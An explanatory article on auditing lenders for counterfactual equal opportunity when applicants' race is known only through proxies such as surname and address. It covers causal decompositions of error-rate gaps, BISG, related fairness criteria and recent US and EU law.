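# Estimating counterfactual equal opportunity when the protected attribute is seen only through proxies

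## What is being estimated, and why the protected attribute is missing

Equal opportunity is a standard of fairness for yes-or-no decisions such as granting a loan. A decision rule meets the standard when people who deserve the favourable decision get it equally often in every group. Counterfactual versions of the standard concern how much of a gap between groups is caused by group membership, and by which routes. A lender might respond to an applicant's race directly, or to an income that race has already affected. To measure any of this, an auditor would like to know who belongs to which group, but many files don't record it. The auditor then has only proxies, which are observed variables statistically associated with the missing one, such as a surname, an address or somebody's guess at the person's group.

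### Equal opportunity and equal approval rates

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the criterion for machine-learned classifiers. Stating it takes three variables. The protected attribute A is the group membership at issue, with A=1 for the disadvantaged group and A=0 for the advantaged one. The true outcome Y is what the classifier tries to predict, here whether the applicant would repay, and Y=1 is the deserving case. The classifier output Ŷ is the decision under audit, with Ŷ=1 for approval. Equal opportunity requires

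P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=1).

Each side is one group's true positive rate, which is the share of its would-be repayers whom the lender approves. As an example, we use a hypothetical lender with 1,500 applicants.

| | Group 1 (A=1) | Group 0 (A=0) |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay (Y=1) | 400 | 600 |
| Would repay, and approved | 240 (60%) | 480 (80%) |
| Would not repay (Y=0) | 200 | 300 |
| Would not repay, and approved | 120 (60%) | 60 (20%) |
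| All applicants | 600 | 900 |
| All approved | 360 (60%) | 540 (60%) |

Among applicants who would repay, the lender approves 80% of group 0 and 60% of group 1, so it misses equal opportunity by 20 percentage points. Yet it approves 60% of each group overall, so an auditor who compared only overall approval rates (demographic parity) would find nothing wrong. The rows for applicants who would not repay show why the two criteria disagree. In group 0, the lender mostly picks out the applicants who would repay, while in group 1 it approves applicants at the same rate whether or not they would repay. Hardt and colleagues point out that this pattern can arise naturally when the lender has little training data on one group.

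Equal opportunity can also hold when approval rates differ. Suppose that half of group 1 and two-thirds of group 0 would repay, and that a lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those people. Everyone who would repay gets a loan, so equal opportunity holds, but the approval rates are 50% and 67%. Hardt and colleagues count this in favour of their criterion, because they argue that a perfectly accurate prediction can hardly be discriminatory. That judgement depends heavily on Y being a fair standard. If discrimination in hiring lowered group 1's incomes and therefore its ability to repay, a lender who predicts repayment perfectly will carry that harm into its loan decisions while still satisfying equal opportunity.

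"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" also defines a stricter criterion, equalized odds, which adds the requirement that approval rates be equal among people who would not repay. The lender in the table does not meet this requirement, because those rates differ by 40 percentage points. The table also assumes that we know who would have repaid. Real lenders see repayment only on the loans they made, and estimating Y for refused applicants is a separate problem.

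### A causal graph for the lender

Many different causal processes could have produced the 20-point gap between the two rates. A causal graph describes one such process. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from income to approval means that a change in income can change the approval. A simple graph for the lender needs two more variables. The first is a mediator W, here income, which the attribute affects and which in turn affects the decision. The second is a background variable C, here age, which is correlated with the attribute but is not an effect of it.

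| Arrow | Meaning in the lending case |
|---|---|
| A → Ŷ | The lender responds to group membership itself |
| A → W | Group membership affects income, for instance through hiring |
| W → Ŷ, W → Y | Income affects the lender's decision and the ability to repay |
| C → W, C → Ŷ, C → Y | Age affects income, the decision and repayment |
| A ↔ C | Group and age share a cause outside the graph, such as when each group's families immigrated |

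Variables in such a graph can be associated through causal or non-causal paths. A → W → Ŷ is a causal path from group to decision, while A ↔ C → Ŷ is non-causal. If group 1 is younger and the lender favours long credit histories, group 1 will fare worse even though changing a person's group would change nothing along the second path. Age is also a confounder of income and approval, meaning a common cause of both. Older applicants tend to earn more and have longer credit histories, so income and approval would rise together even if the lender never looked at income.

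Conditioning on a variable means comparing only people who share its value. An auditor can block a path by conditioning on a mediator or a confounder that lies on it. A collider, a variable that two arrows on the path both point into, already blocks the path, and conditioning on it opens the path.

Suppose that half of all applicants have high incomes, half are over forty, age and income are unrelated, and people repay exactly when they have a high income or are over forty. Among those who repay, everyone with a low income is over forty, but only half of those with high incomes are. Selecting the repayers therefore creates an association between age and income. Equal opportunity makes the same selection because it conditions on Y=1. Y is a collider on the path A → W → Y ← C, so group and age can be associated among would-be repayers even if they are unrelated in the applicant pool.

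Income is both a mediator on A → W → Ŷ and a collider on A → W ← C → Ŷ. An auditor who compares applicants of equal income, hoping to isolate the lender's direct response to race, closes the first path but opens the second, and has to condition on age as well to close it. Whether adjusting for a variable helps depends on the graph, so controlling for more variables is not always safer.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, and the variables that depend on it change accordingly. Setting everyone's income, W, to $50,000 removes the arrows into W, so age and group no longer influence it. Selecting the applicants who already earn $50,000 leaves those arrows in place, and those applicants may differ by age and group in ways that also affect approval.

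A counterfactual describes what would have happened to a particular person had A been different, given what did happen to her. Working it out requires equations as well as a causal graph. Suppose that an applicant's income in thousands of dollars is W = 50 − 10A + U, where U stands for everything about the applicant that the graph leaves out, and that the lender approves incomes of 45 or more. An applicant in group 1 earns 42, so the lender refuses her. Her U must be 2. If U stays at 2 and A is set to 0, her income becomes 52, which the lender would approve. Under these equations, her group membership caused the refusal by lowering her income. People disagree about what it would mean to set someone's race and what should be held fixed when doing so, but every claim that race caused a gap relies on some such comparison. Counterfactual error rates apply the comparison to whole groups and divide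 an error-rate gap among direct, indirect and non-causal links.

### Why nobody recorded the attribute

The lender's files usually don't record A, which makes it a latent variable. It still belongs in the graph because it affects other variables there.

In American consumer credit, the protected attribute is missing mainly for legal reasons. According to *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that supervises fair lending at many lenders, fair-lending analysis requires applicants' race and ethnicity, but auto lenders and other non-mortgage lenders generally may not collect them. The Chicago Fed reports that borrowers with similar credit profiles pay different interest rates on car loans. It gives default risk, negotiating skill and discrimination as possible explanations,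 but the loan data generally lack the demographic information needed to test for discrimination.

Health plans often lack this information too, and researchers who work with administrative health records were early users of proxies for it. Even when an organisation is allowed to ask, people can decline to answer. An American lender that asks about race to test its own compliance must tell applicants that they don't have to answer.

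Some firms leave the attribute out on purpose because they believe a classifier that does not take it as an input cannot discriminate. Hardt and colleagues call this approach ineffective, because other features can predict the attribute. A surname or a postcode, for example, may provide most of the information that a race column would. Because such features predict the attribute, an auditor can also use them as proxies for it.

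### Race probabilities from a surname and an address

The best-known proxy method in American lending is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Elliott and colleagues published in a health-services journal in 2009. It combines two public census tables. One lists surnames held by at least 100 people and gives the share of people with each surname who fall in each of six race and ethnicity categories. The other counts the residents of small areas by category.

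Write r for race, s for surname and g for the area of residence. By Bayes' rule, P(r | s, g) is proportional to P(r | s) · P(g | r, s). The census tables do not supply the last factor, the chance that a person of race r named s lives in area g. BISG replaces it with P(g | r), the fraction of all adults of race r who live there:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) · P(g | r′),

where the sum runs over all the categories r′.

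In an example from the CFPB, 73% of people with the surname Smith report being non-Hispanic White. For simplicity, we can merge the other five categories into one, with 27%. Suppose a Smith lives in a census block group (an area with typically a thousand or so residents) that houses 2 of every million non-Hispanic White adults in the country and 12 of every million other adults. Multiplying each surname percentage by the corresponding block group rate gives 0.73 × 2 = 1.46 and 0.27 × 12 = 3.24. The probability that this Smith is non-Hispanic White is therefore 1.46 / (1.46 + 3.24), or about 31%, compared with 73% from the surname alone.

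Replacing P(g | r, s) with P(g | r) assumes that, among people of one race, surname carries no information about where they live. This assumption fails if, for example, Korean and Vietnamese families, who share one category in the census tables, settle in different districts. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites work by Greengard and Gelman on the bias this assumption introduces. Their remedy uses state voter files, which record surname and location together.

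The surname list that the CFPB used in 2014 had 151,671 names and covered about 90% of the population. The agency dropped applicants whose surnames were not on the list, whereas Elliott and colleagues had kept such people by assigning them the racial mix of people with unlisted surnames. If unlisted surnames are more common in some groups than in others, dropping those applicants changes the mix of groups in the audit.

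The agency reported that BISG predicts individuals' self-reported race better than surname or address alone, but a gap computed from good predictions can still be biased.

Regulators have used these probabilities in enforcement. In December 2013 the CFPB and the Department of Justice ordered the auto lender Ally to pay $80 million in damages and $18 million in penalties. They had determined that more than 235,000 African-American, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers paid higher interest rates because of Ally's pricing system. Ally's files did not record race, so the agencies used BISG to estimate that number from borrowers' names and addresses.

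### The law in December 2026

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, governs both what lenders may ask and what counts as discrimination. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a creditor may not ask about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex, apart from exceptions such as self-tests, though many mortgage and small-business lenders have to collect some of this information. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), issued in April and effective 21 July, ended disparate-impact liability under the Act, meaning liability for neutral practices that fall disproportionately on one group without adequate justification. The agency reasoned that the Act lacks the effects-based wording found in other statutes, and that the old "effects test" rested solely on legislative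 history. Under the amended *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, the Act applies to a neutral criterion only if it works as a proxy designed or applied with the intention of favouring or disfavouring a group. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three co-plaintiffs are challenging the rule in court, but according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) they did not seek a preliminary injunction, and briefing runs until 12 January 2027. For now, an unexplained gap between groups carries less weight under this Act than it did a year ago, and evidence of how group membership entered the decision probably carries more. The Fair Housing Act is separate, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it in 2015.

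European Union law restricts the use of special categories of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, health and religion. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally let providers (developers) of high-risk AI systems process such data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a, in force since 27 July according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The permission now also covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, and AI systems outside the high-risk class, though it creates no duty to look for bias in these added cases. The processing must be strictly necessary, and allowed only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. An auditor who can show that proxies leave the measure undetermined therefore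 has an argument for using the real attribute. The organisation must also keep the data from other parties, which is awkward for an outside auditor, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. Annex III of the Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the obligations for Annex III uses apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

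### Two separate obstacles to identification

A quantity is identified when the distribution of the observed data and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely. Estimation means approximating an identified quantity from a finite sample. A larger sample makes estimates more precise, but it cannot make an unidentified quantity identified.

Even the non-causal gap cannot be identified when the protected attribute is hidden. If the group column is missing for the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example who would repay, the auditor sees only that the lender approved 720 of them. Even if the auditor knows from another source that 400 of the applicants belong to group 1, many gaps are possible. The lender may have approved all 600 members of group 0 and only 120 of group 1, a gap of 70 points against group 1. Or it may have approved all 400 members of group 1 and 320 of group 0, a gap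 of 47 points in group 1's favour. The true 20-point gap lies between these extremes, but the auditor cannot tell from the data which value in the range is correct. Increasing the sample from 1,000 applicants to a million would cut the margin of error on the 72% approval rate from about 3 points to about a tenth of a point, but it would not narrow the range for the gap. Narrowing that range requires proxies and assumptions about how they relate to A.

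Because the measure is counterfactual, it may not be identifiable even when every applicant's group is recorded. Hardt and colleagues showed this with two causal stories, coding both group and repayment as +1 or −1. In the first, 88% of one group and 12% of the other would repay. A feature such as financial activity equals the repayment code plus random noise, and the most accurate score adds the group label to that feature, which amounts to profiling by group. In the second, group affects wealth, and wealth alone determines the chance of repaying. The most accurate score is wealth itself, without the group label. Hardt and colleagues chose the distribution of wealth so that group, repayment and score have the same joint distribution in both stories, so each group's true positive rate is also the same in both at every cut-off. But switching an applicant's group label from −1 to +1, with the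 other inputs held fixed, raises the score by two units in the first story and leaves it unchanged in the second.

Recording the features does not identify the correct causal structure either. Hardt and colleagues show that both structures remain possible even when the auditor has the joint distribution of all the features, because in their construction wealth equals the group label plus the financial-activity feature. Distinguishing the two requires an assumption about what causes what. A lender would need that assumption even if every applicant stated their race. If it had the correct causal graph but no race data, it would still not know how often it approves the creditworthy members of each group.

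## Choosing the counterfactual measure

"Counterfactual equal opportunity" can refer to two different quantities. In an audit of a lender, it can mean whether the lender's decision would change if the applicant's group were different, or how the same applicant would have fared under a different decision. An auditor has to choose between them before looking for proxies, because they need different data and assumptions. There are also many other causal definitions of fairness. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) examine nineteen in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, and warn that an auditor who picks the wrong one may find unfairness in a fair system or miss it in an unfair one.

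### Three classifiers with the same gap

*Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) uses COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, to introduce the problem. Ŷ=1 is the unfavourable prediction, that the defendant will reoffend, and the error at issue is a false positive, which is making this prediction for someone who would not. In the paper's causal graph, race (A) affects prior convictions (W) and is associated with background characteristics such as age (C), but does not cause them. The paper then takes an extreme case in which A, W and C always have the same value, so every Black defendant has prior convictions and falls in one background category, while every white defendant has none and falls in the other.

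One classifier predicts reoffending for every Black defendant, a second for everyone with prior convictions, and a third for everyone in the first background category. Among defendants who would not reoffend, all three flag every Black defendant and no white defendant, so the gap in false positive rates is 1, the largest possible. But the first classifier uses race itself, the second uses something race has affected, and the third uses something race did not cause. An auditor who saw only race, outcome and prediction could not tell the three apart, as in Hardt and colleagues' two causal stories.

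### Direct, indirect and spurious parts

Zhang and Bareinboim define a counterfactual error rate for each of these routes. The same definitions apply to the lender's approval of people who would repay.

Ŷ(a, W(a′)) denotes the decision an applicant would get if the lender saw her as a member of group a and her income were what it would have been in group a′. Her age stays the same because group does not affect it. Ŷ(a) is short for Ŷ(a, W(a)). For a member of group 0, Ŷ(0) is the actual decision.

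The counterfactual direct error rate is

DE(0→1) = P(Ŷ(1, W(0))=1 | A=0, Y=1) − P(Ŷ(0)=1 | A=0, Y=1).

For an applicant in group 0 who would repay, the measure is how her chance of approval would change if the lender saw her as a member of group 1, with her income and age unchanged.

The counterfactual indirect error rate is

IE(0→1) = P(Ŷ(0, W(1))=1 | A=0, Y=1) − P(Ŷ(0)=1 | A=0, Y=1).

How would the same applicant's chance change if she had the income she would have had in group 1, while the lender still saw her as a member of group 0?

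The counterfactual spurious error rate is

SE(0→1) = P(Ŷ(0)=1 | A=1, Y=1) − P(Ŷ(0)=1 | A=0, Y=1).

Among applicants who would repay, we can compare the chance of approval that a member of group 1 would have had in group 0 with the chance that an actual member of group 0 has. Any difference must come from characteristics that group membership does not affect, such as age.

These quantities add up to the observed gap:

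P(Ŷ=1 | A=1, Y=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | A=0, Y=1) = DE(0→1) − IE(1→0) − SE(1→0).

The reversed arrows mean that 0 and 1 swap places in the imagined groups, but IE(1→0) still concerns applicants who are actually in group 0. The minus signs undo the reversal, so the formula goes from one group's approval rate to the other's in three steps. The two middle rates below are hypothetical, since nobody can observe them.

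| Applicants who would repay | Approval rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 as it is | 80% | |
| Group 0, if the lender saw them as group 1 | 75% | −5 points, direct |
| Group 0, if they also had the incomes they would have had in group 1 | 65% | −10 points, indirect |
| Group 1 as it is | 60% | −5 points, spurious |

The steps sum to −20 points because each intermediate rate is added once and subtracted once. The formula is therefore an identity that holds for any classifier and any causal model, but it does not make the intermediate rates easier to determine.

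The order in which we change the group label and income can affect how much of the gap counts as direct or indirect. In their technical report, Zhang and Bareinboim give three other versions of the formula, which change income before the label or start from group 1. Suppose a lender refuses only people who are both in group 1 and on a low income. Everyone would repay, everyone in group 0 has a high income, and everyone in group 1 has a low income because of their group membership. If we start with group 0 and change the label first, everyone keeps their approval until we lower their incomes, so the whole 100-point gap is indirect. If we lower incomes first, everyone keeps their approval until we change the label, so the whole gap is direct. An auditor should choose the order in advance or report the results for both.

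The indirect part also depends on a judgement about who deserves the loan. An applicant in group 0 who would repay might have earned too little to repay had she been in group 1. The formula selects people by whether they would repay in the actual world, so if the lender would refuse her at the lower income, that refusal adds to the indirect part even though the lender would be right that she could not repay. This seems right to someone who blames the lower income on discrimination, but someone who thinks a lender should answer only for refusing people who can repay will object.

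Finally, a gap can be "spurious" even when group helped produce it. In the earlier example, people repay if they have a high income or are over forty. Suppose that half of each group is over forty. Half of group 0 has a high income, regardless of age, but discrimination in hiring means that nobody in group 1 does. Then two-thirds of the would-be repayers in group 0 are over forty, compared with all of those in group 1. A lender that approves everyone over forty and nobody else therefore approves 67% of would-be repayers in group 0 and 100% in group 1. Changing any applicant's group would not change her approval, so the 33-point gap is entirely spurious. Yet age and group are unrelated in the applicant pool, and the gap exists only because group affected who could repay.

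### A smaller gap with a larger direct part

Parts of a disparity with opposite signs can cancel, so an auditor who looks only at the observed rates can miss them. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that dismisses 5.8% of teachers with weak classes and 5.8% of those with strong ones. But a school's location affects both the strength of its classes and the risk of dismissal. After adjusting for location, they find that the system would dismiss 13% of teachers if all had weak classes and 4.4% if all had strong ones.

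The same thing can happen when a developer tries to fix a gap. Zhang and Bareinboim simulated data in which race, background, a mediator and the true outcome all affect another variable, and trained three classifiers on the same features. The first had no fairness constraint, the second had to halve the total gap in false positive rates, and the third had to halve each part of that gap. The reported parts have signs chosen so that the parts sum to the total, so we can fill in the last column by subtraction.

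| Constraint | Accuracy | Total gap | Direct part | Indirect and spurious parts together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | −0.476 | 0.381 | −0.857 |
| Halve the total gap | 90.4% | −0.238 | 0.620 | −0.858 |
| Halve each part | 90.1% | −0.238 | 0.191 | −0.430 |

A negative total means that group 1 had the lower false positive rate. The positive direct part means that the classifier's use of the group label raised false positives for group 1. Halving the total gap barely changed the indirect and spurious parts. The gap shrank only because the classifier used the label more heavily against group 1, which offset more of the advantage that group had through other routes. Constraining each part gave the same total with less than a third of the direct part, but lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points.

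We can't tell from one simulation with strong dependencies between its variables how often this happens with real lenders. But the simulation does show that the total can fall while direct discrimination rises, so an auditor who wants to know whether a lender has stopped responding to race needs to estimate the direct part itself.

### What blindness rules out

If a lender uses a blind classifier, the direct part is zero for every applicant, because the classifier receives no group label and so changing the label cannot change its output. Zhang and Bareinboim prove this formally, but it follows almost immediately from the definition. It is also one of the few results here that still hold when A is missing, because an auditor who inspects the classifier and confirms that group is not an input knows the direct part is zero without knowing anyone's group.

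If a blind lender still has a 20-point gap, all 20 points come through mediators such as income, proxies that the lender uses as inputs, or background variables such as age. Because there is no direct part, the order in which we change label and income also stops mattering. We still have to divide the 20 points between the indirect and spurious parts.

Whether a proxy's contribution counts as indirect or spurious depends on the causal graph. If group membership limits where people can live, postcode is a mediator and its contribution is indirect. If a surname and a group label come from the same ancestry, and neither affects the other, the surname's contribution is spurious.

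A zero direct part is therefore weak evidence that a lender did not discriminate. A lender that refused everyone from certain postcodes because of the race of the people living there would still have a zero direct part. The amended Regulation B covers a lender that chooses a neutral criterion as a proxy in order to discriminate, but no counterfactual error rate measures intention. Blindness also depends on the whole decision, so a blind model does not make the decision blind if a loan officer meets the applicant and can override the model.

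### Counterfactual fairness

A better-known measure combines the direct and indirect routes. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every applicant with observed features x in group a,

P(Ŷ(a)=1 | X=x, A=a) = P(Ŷ(a′)=1 | X=x, A=a).

A decision is counterfactually fair if the applicant would have had the same chance of approval had she belonged to the other group, with everything that her group affects changed accordingly. A lender that requires an income of $45,000 fails this test for the applicant who earned $42,000 but would have earned $52,000 in group 0. A lender can guarantee counterfactual fairness by using only variables that group membership does not affect. In her case, those include age and the leftover term U in the income equation, but not income.

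Kusner and colleagues use car insurance to show why ignoring race does not guarantee fair prices. In their example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race. Suppose a person's taste for red cars is X = A + U, where A encodes race, U is aggressiveness, and accident risk equals U. An insurer that knows both X and A can use race to compute U = X − A and base its prices on U, which makes them counterfactually fair.

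Under the previous decomposition, race has a direct effect of −1 on that insurer's prediction and an indirect effect of +1. Counterfactual fairness requires only that the two effects cancel. Zhang and Bareinboim found the same in a simulation of true positive rates. They trained a classifier to keep the overall causal effect of race small, and it had a direct effect of −0.102 and an indirect effect of 0.096. An auditor who has to report whether a lender uses race cannot rely on this measure.

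Counterfactual fairness also does not refer to the true outcome Y, so it neither implies equal opportunity nor follows from it. The lender that approves only applicants over forty is counterfactually fair, because group does not affect age, but it violates equal opportunity by 33 points. Conversely, a lender with perfect foresight satisfies equal opportunity, but Kusner and colleagues show that it is not counterfactually fair if some applicants would default only because prejudiced employers refused to hire them.

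All of this requires deciding what it would mean for someone to have belonged to another group. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, ask what we should imagine for Bob, a Black defendant, if he were White. His parents might be White, or his grandparents, and he might have grown up in the same neighbourhood or a different one. The paper doesn't try to settle this. For the lender, the answer affects how much of the gap counts as indirect and how much as spurious. If a White Bob would have lived elsewhere, neighbourhood is a mediator and its contribution is indirect, but if he would have lived in the same place, its contribution is spurious. The total gap is the same either way, but an auditor has to state which counterfactual she is assuming.

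Anthis and Veitch also show that under some causal structures, a predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when it satisfies equalized odds, so an auditor can test for equalized odds without computing counterfactuals. One such structure is selection on the label, where both group and true outcome affect who enters the dataset. Medical records have this structure if sick people and people of higher social status are both more likely to have lab tests. When Anthis and Veitch introduced this kind of selection into census income data with a simulated protected attribute, their counterfactually fair predictor missed equalized odds by 0.2 percentage points, while its rates of positive predictions differed by 13 points between groups. When they instead introduced errors in the recorded outcome, the same kind of predictor missed equalized odds by 9 points.

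The equivalence depends on three strong assumptions: group does not affect the true outcome, nothing outside the graph causes both group and the other variables, and effects do not cancel exactly. The first two fail for the lender, because group affects repayment through income, and group and age share a cause. The lender's observed error rates therefore cannot replace a test of counterfactual fairness.

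### Equal chances at equal qualifications

Wang, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions*, use the phrase "equal opportunities" for something narrower. Their criterion requires that changing a person's group, with all her other attributes held fixed, leaves her chance of a favourable decision unchanged. In their simulated admissions data, a woman and a man with the same test score of 85 had predicted chances of 67% and 84%. Their method takes a predictor f(a, x) that uses group, and averages over the groups in proportion to their shares of the population:

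f_eo(x) = P(A=0) · f(0, x) + P(A=1) · f(1, x).

Both applicants then had a chance of roughly three-quarters. Wang and colleagues prove that this predictor stays closest to the original among all those that meet the criterion. Dropping sex and retraining also meets the criterion, but the test score may then absorb some of the effect of sex, because the two are correlated.

Despite its name, the criterion does not require equal true positive rates. If women have lower test scores because they had less access to test preparation, deserving women may be admitted at a lower rate than deserving men, and the criterion permits this. Every blind classifier meets it, so it cannot help an auditor who wants to explain a blind lender's gap. It suits a developer who has group labels for training and wants to remove their direct influence.

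### Counterfactuals about the decision

The measures so far all involve a hypothetical change of group, whereas *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) considers a hypothetical change of decision. The paper studies tools that predict a bad outcome so that somebody can prevent it. For example, a school might use one to find students who are likely to fail an exam and give them tutors. Here Y=1 means the student fails, and Ŷ=1 means the tool flags the student for help.

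When the help works, the observed outcomes become misleading. In one of their examples, every tutored student passes, but tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. A tool that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will have a higher false positive rate for boys, because some of the boys it flagged were tutored and passed. Those flags were correct, so they don't make the tool unfair.

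The remedy is to condition on Y⁰, the outcome a person would have had without the intervention. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, define counterfactual equalized odds as independence of Ŷ and A given Y⁰. If we require this only for people who would have had the bad outcome, we get what they call counterfactual equal opportunity:

P(Ŷ=1 | Y⁰=1, A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y⁰=1, A=1).

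A simulation by Mishler and colleagues shows how far counterfactual equal opportunity can diverge from the ordinary criterion. Before the school adopts a tool, 60% of minority students who need a tutor have one, compared with 40% of majority students in need. In both groups, the tool flags 80% of students who fail and 10% of those who pass, so it satisfies ordinary equalized odds. The simulation assumes that, within each group, a flag depends on need only through the observed outcome. If tutoring always works, the 40% of minority students in need who have no tutor fail and the other 60% pass, so the tool flags 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10% = 38% of all minority students in need. For majority students in need, the figure is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52%.

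If the school then tutored exactly the students the tool flags, the share of minority students in need who have a tutor would fall from 60% to 38%, and the majority share would rise from 40% to 52%. The tool is worse at finding minority students in need because the school used to help a larger share of them. Coston and colleagues prove that equality in the observed measure implies equality in the counterfactual one only under a balance condition, which they consider unlikely to hold in practice. In their experiments, correcting inequality in the observed measure sometimes increased inequality in the counterfactual one.

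Estimating these rates requires that the records include everything that influenced both the past intervention and the outcome, that everyone had some chance of receiving no intervention, and that one person's intervention did not affect another's outcome. It also requires A, since the rates are specific to each group, but it doesn't require a theory of what race causes.

Coston and colleagues prefer this approach partly because they think counterfactuals about the attribute can do harm. For example, a girl may be likely to fail because parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. A school that treated her as if she had always been a boy might deny her a tutor that she needs because of the discrimination. This is a good argument against basing decisions on counterfactual predictions in such cases. It is a much weaker argument against decomposing an error gap,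 because the auditor is explaining past decisions and doesn't propose to treat anyone as a member of another group.

The two meanings can be combined in lending. "Would repay" describes the outcome if the loan is granted, so the lender's 20-point gap is already a version of counterfactual equal opportunity in Mishler and colleagues' sense, with granting the loan taking the place of going without a tutor. An auditor can define Y as repayment if the loan is granted, then divide the gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts.

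### Which measure to use

Counterfactual error rates suit an auditor who wants to know why creditworthy applicants in one group get fewer loans, because they split the equal opportunity gap into parts. Someone designing a tool that directs help to people at risk should probably start with counterfactual equalized odds. Computing most of these measures requires the recorded group, but an auditor can determine a blind classifier's direct part, or check whether a rule gives equal chances at equal qualifications, by inspecting the rule.

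| Measure | Question | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity gap | Does the lender approve would-be repayers equally often in both groups? | Group, true outcome and decision |
| Counterfactual direct error rate | Would a would-be repayer's chance change if the lender saw her as a member of the other group? | Group, true outcome, the classifier's inputs and a causal graph; zero if the classifier is blind |
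| Counterfactual indirect error rate | Would her chance change if she had the income she would have had in the other group? | The same data, and assumptions about how group affects each mediator |
| Counterfactual spurious error rate | What difference would remain if both groups' would-be repayers had belonged to the same group? | The same data, including the background variables |
| Counterfactual fairness | Would this person's chance be the same if she had belonged to the other group? | Group and features, and usually a full set of causal equations; no true outcome |
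| Equal opportunities, as Wang and colleagues define them | Do people with the same other attributes have the same chance whatever their group? | The decision rule; group labels as well for building the averaged predictor |
| Counterfactual equalized odds | Among people with the same outcome in the absence of help, does the tool flag both groups equally often? | Group, past interventions, outcomes, and everything that influenced both the interventions and the outcomes |

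## Placing the hidden attribute, its proxies and the classifier in a causal graph

A proxy that predicts group well can still mislead the auditor. For example, if the lender uses postcodes in its decisions, postcode is related to approval both directly and through group, and the auditor has to separate the two relationships. A causal graph shows where such problems arise.

### Drawing the graph

An auditor can build the lender's graph in six steps.

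1. Draw the group A, even though nobody recorded it.
2. Add background variables C such as age, and join any that share a cause with group to A with a two-headed arrow.
3. Add mediators W such as income, with arrows from A and from any background variable that affects them.
4. Add the true outcome Y, with an arrow from everything that affects whether the applicant would repay.
5. Add the decision Ŷ, with an arrow from each input to the classifier and from nothing else.
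6. Add the proxies one at a time.

Leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim than drawing one. An arrow from age to repayment allows a direct effect of any size, including a negligible one, whereas a missing arrow means there is no direct effect.

For each proxy, the auditor asks whether group affects it, whether it shares a cause with group, whether it affects repayment, and whether the classifier uses it. For a lender that scores applicants on income, age and postcode, the answers might be as follows.

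| Proxy | Does group affect it? | Does it share a cause with group? | Does it affect repayment? | Does the classifier use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer's guess at the applicant's group, from a photo the lender never saw | Yes | No | No | No |
| Surname | No | Yes, ancestry | No | No |
| Postcode | Yes, through housing discrimination | Yes, where the family first settled | Yes, through local jobs | Yes |

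The variables to condition on depend on whether group affects a proxy or only shares a cause with it. If only group affects the reviewer's guess, conditioning on group blocks every path from the guess to the rest of the graph. Surname and group instead share a cause, ancestry, and group and age may share another. This would create the path surname ← ancestry → A ← other cause → age, where A is group. Group is a collider on this path, so comparing people within one group opens it. Surname can then predict age within a group, and through age the lender's decision. Conditioning on age as well as group blocks this path to the decision.

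### Four positions for a proxy

The simplest graphs differ only in the arrows around the proxy. The table shows what each implies about people in the same group.

| Position of the proxy | Arrows | Among all applicants in a group | Among would-be repayers in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| It only reflects group | A → Z | Proxy and decision are independent | Proxy and decision are independent |
| It is also a classifier input | A → Z → Ŷ | Dependent | Dependent |
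| It affects the true outcome | A → Z → Y | Independent | Dependent |
| Two proxies reflect a finer category N | N → A, N → Z₁, N → Z₂ | The two proxies are dependent | The two proxies are dependent |

If the reviewer's guess depends only on group, then within a group it carries no information about income, age, repayment or approval. In symbols, Z is independent of Ŷ given A, and also given A and Y=1. Two reviewers who make unrelated mistakes would also give independent guesses within each group, and methods that recover the groups from three such proxies rely on this independence. These assumptions can easily fail. If the reviewer misjudges older people more often, the graph needs an arrow from age to the guess, and the guess then predicts approval within a group. The same happens if the reviewer knows who got a loan and lets that influence the guess.

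A classifier may use a proxy directly, as when a loan officer treats applicants differently because of their surnames. Surname then predicts approval even among people of the same race. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) calls this name-based discrimination. It rules out the paper's own method, which assumes that surname has no further bearing on the outcome once we know race, location and other recorded characteristics. The paper also describes a manager who reviews job applications on paper and can't see race but may respond to a name or an address. An auditor who has everything the manager saw can instead assume that race has no further bearing on the decision given that information. This assumption lets surname affect the decision directly but not race, the reverse of what the first assumption allows.

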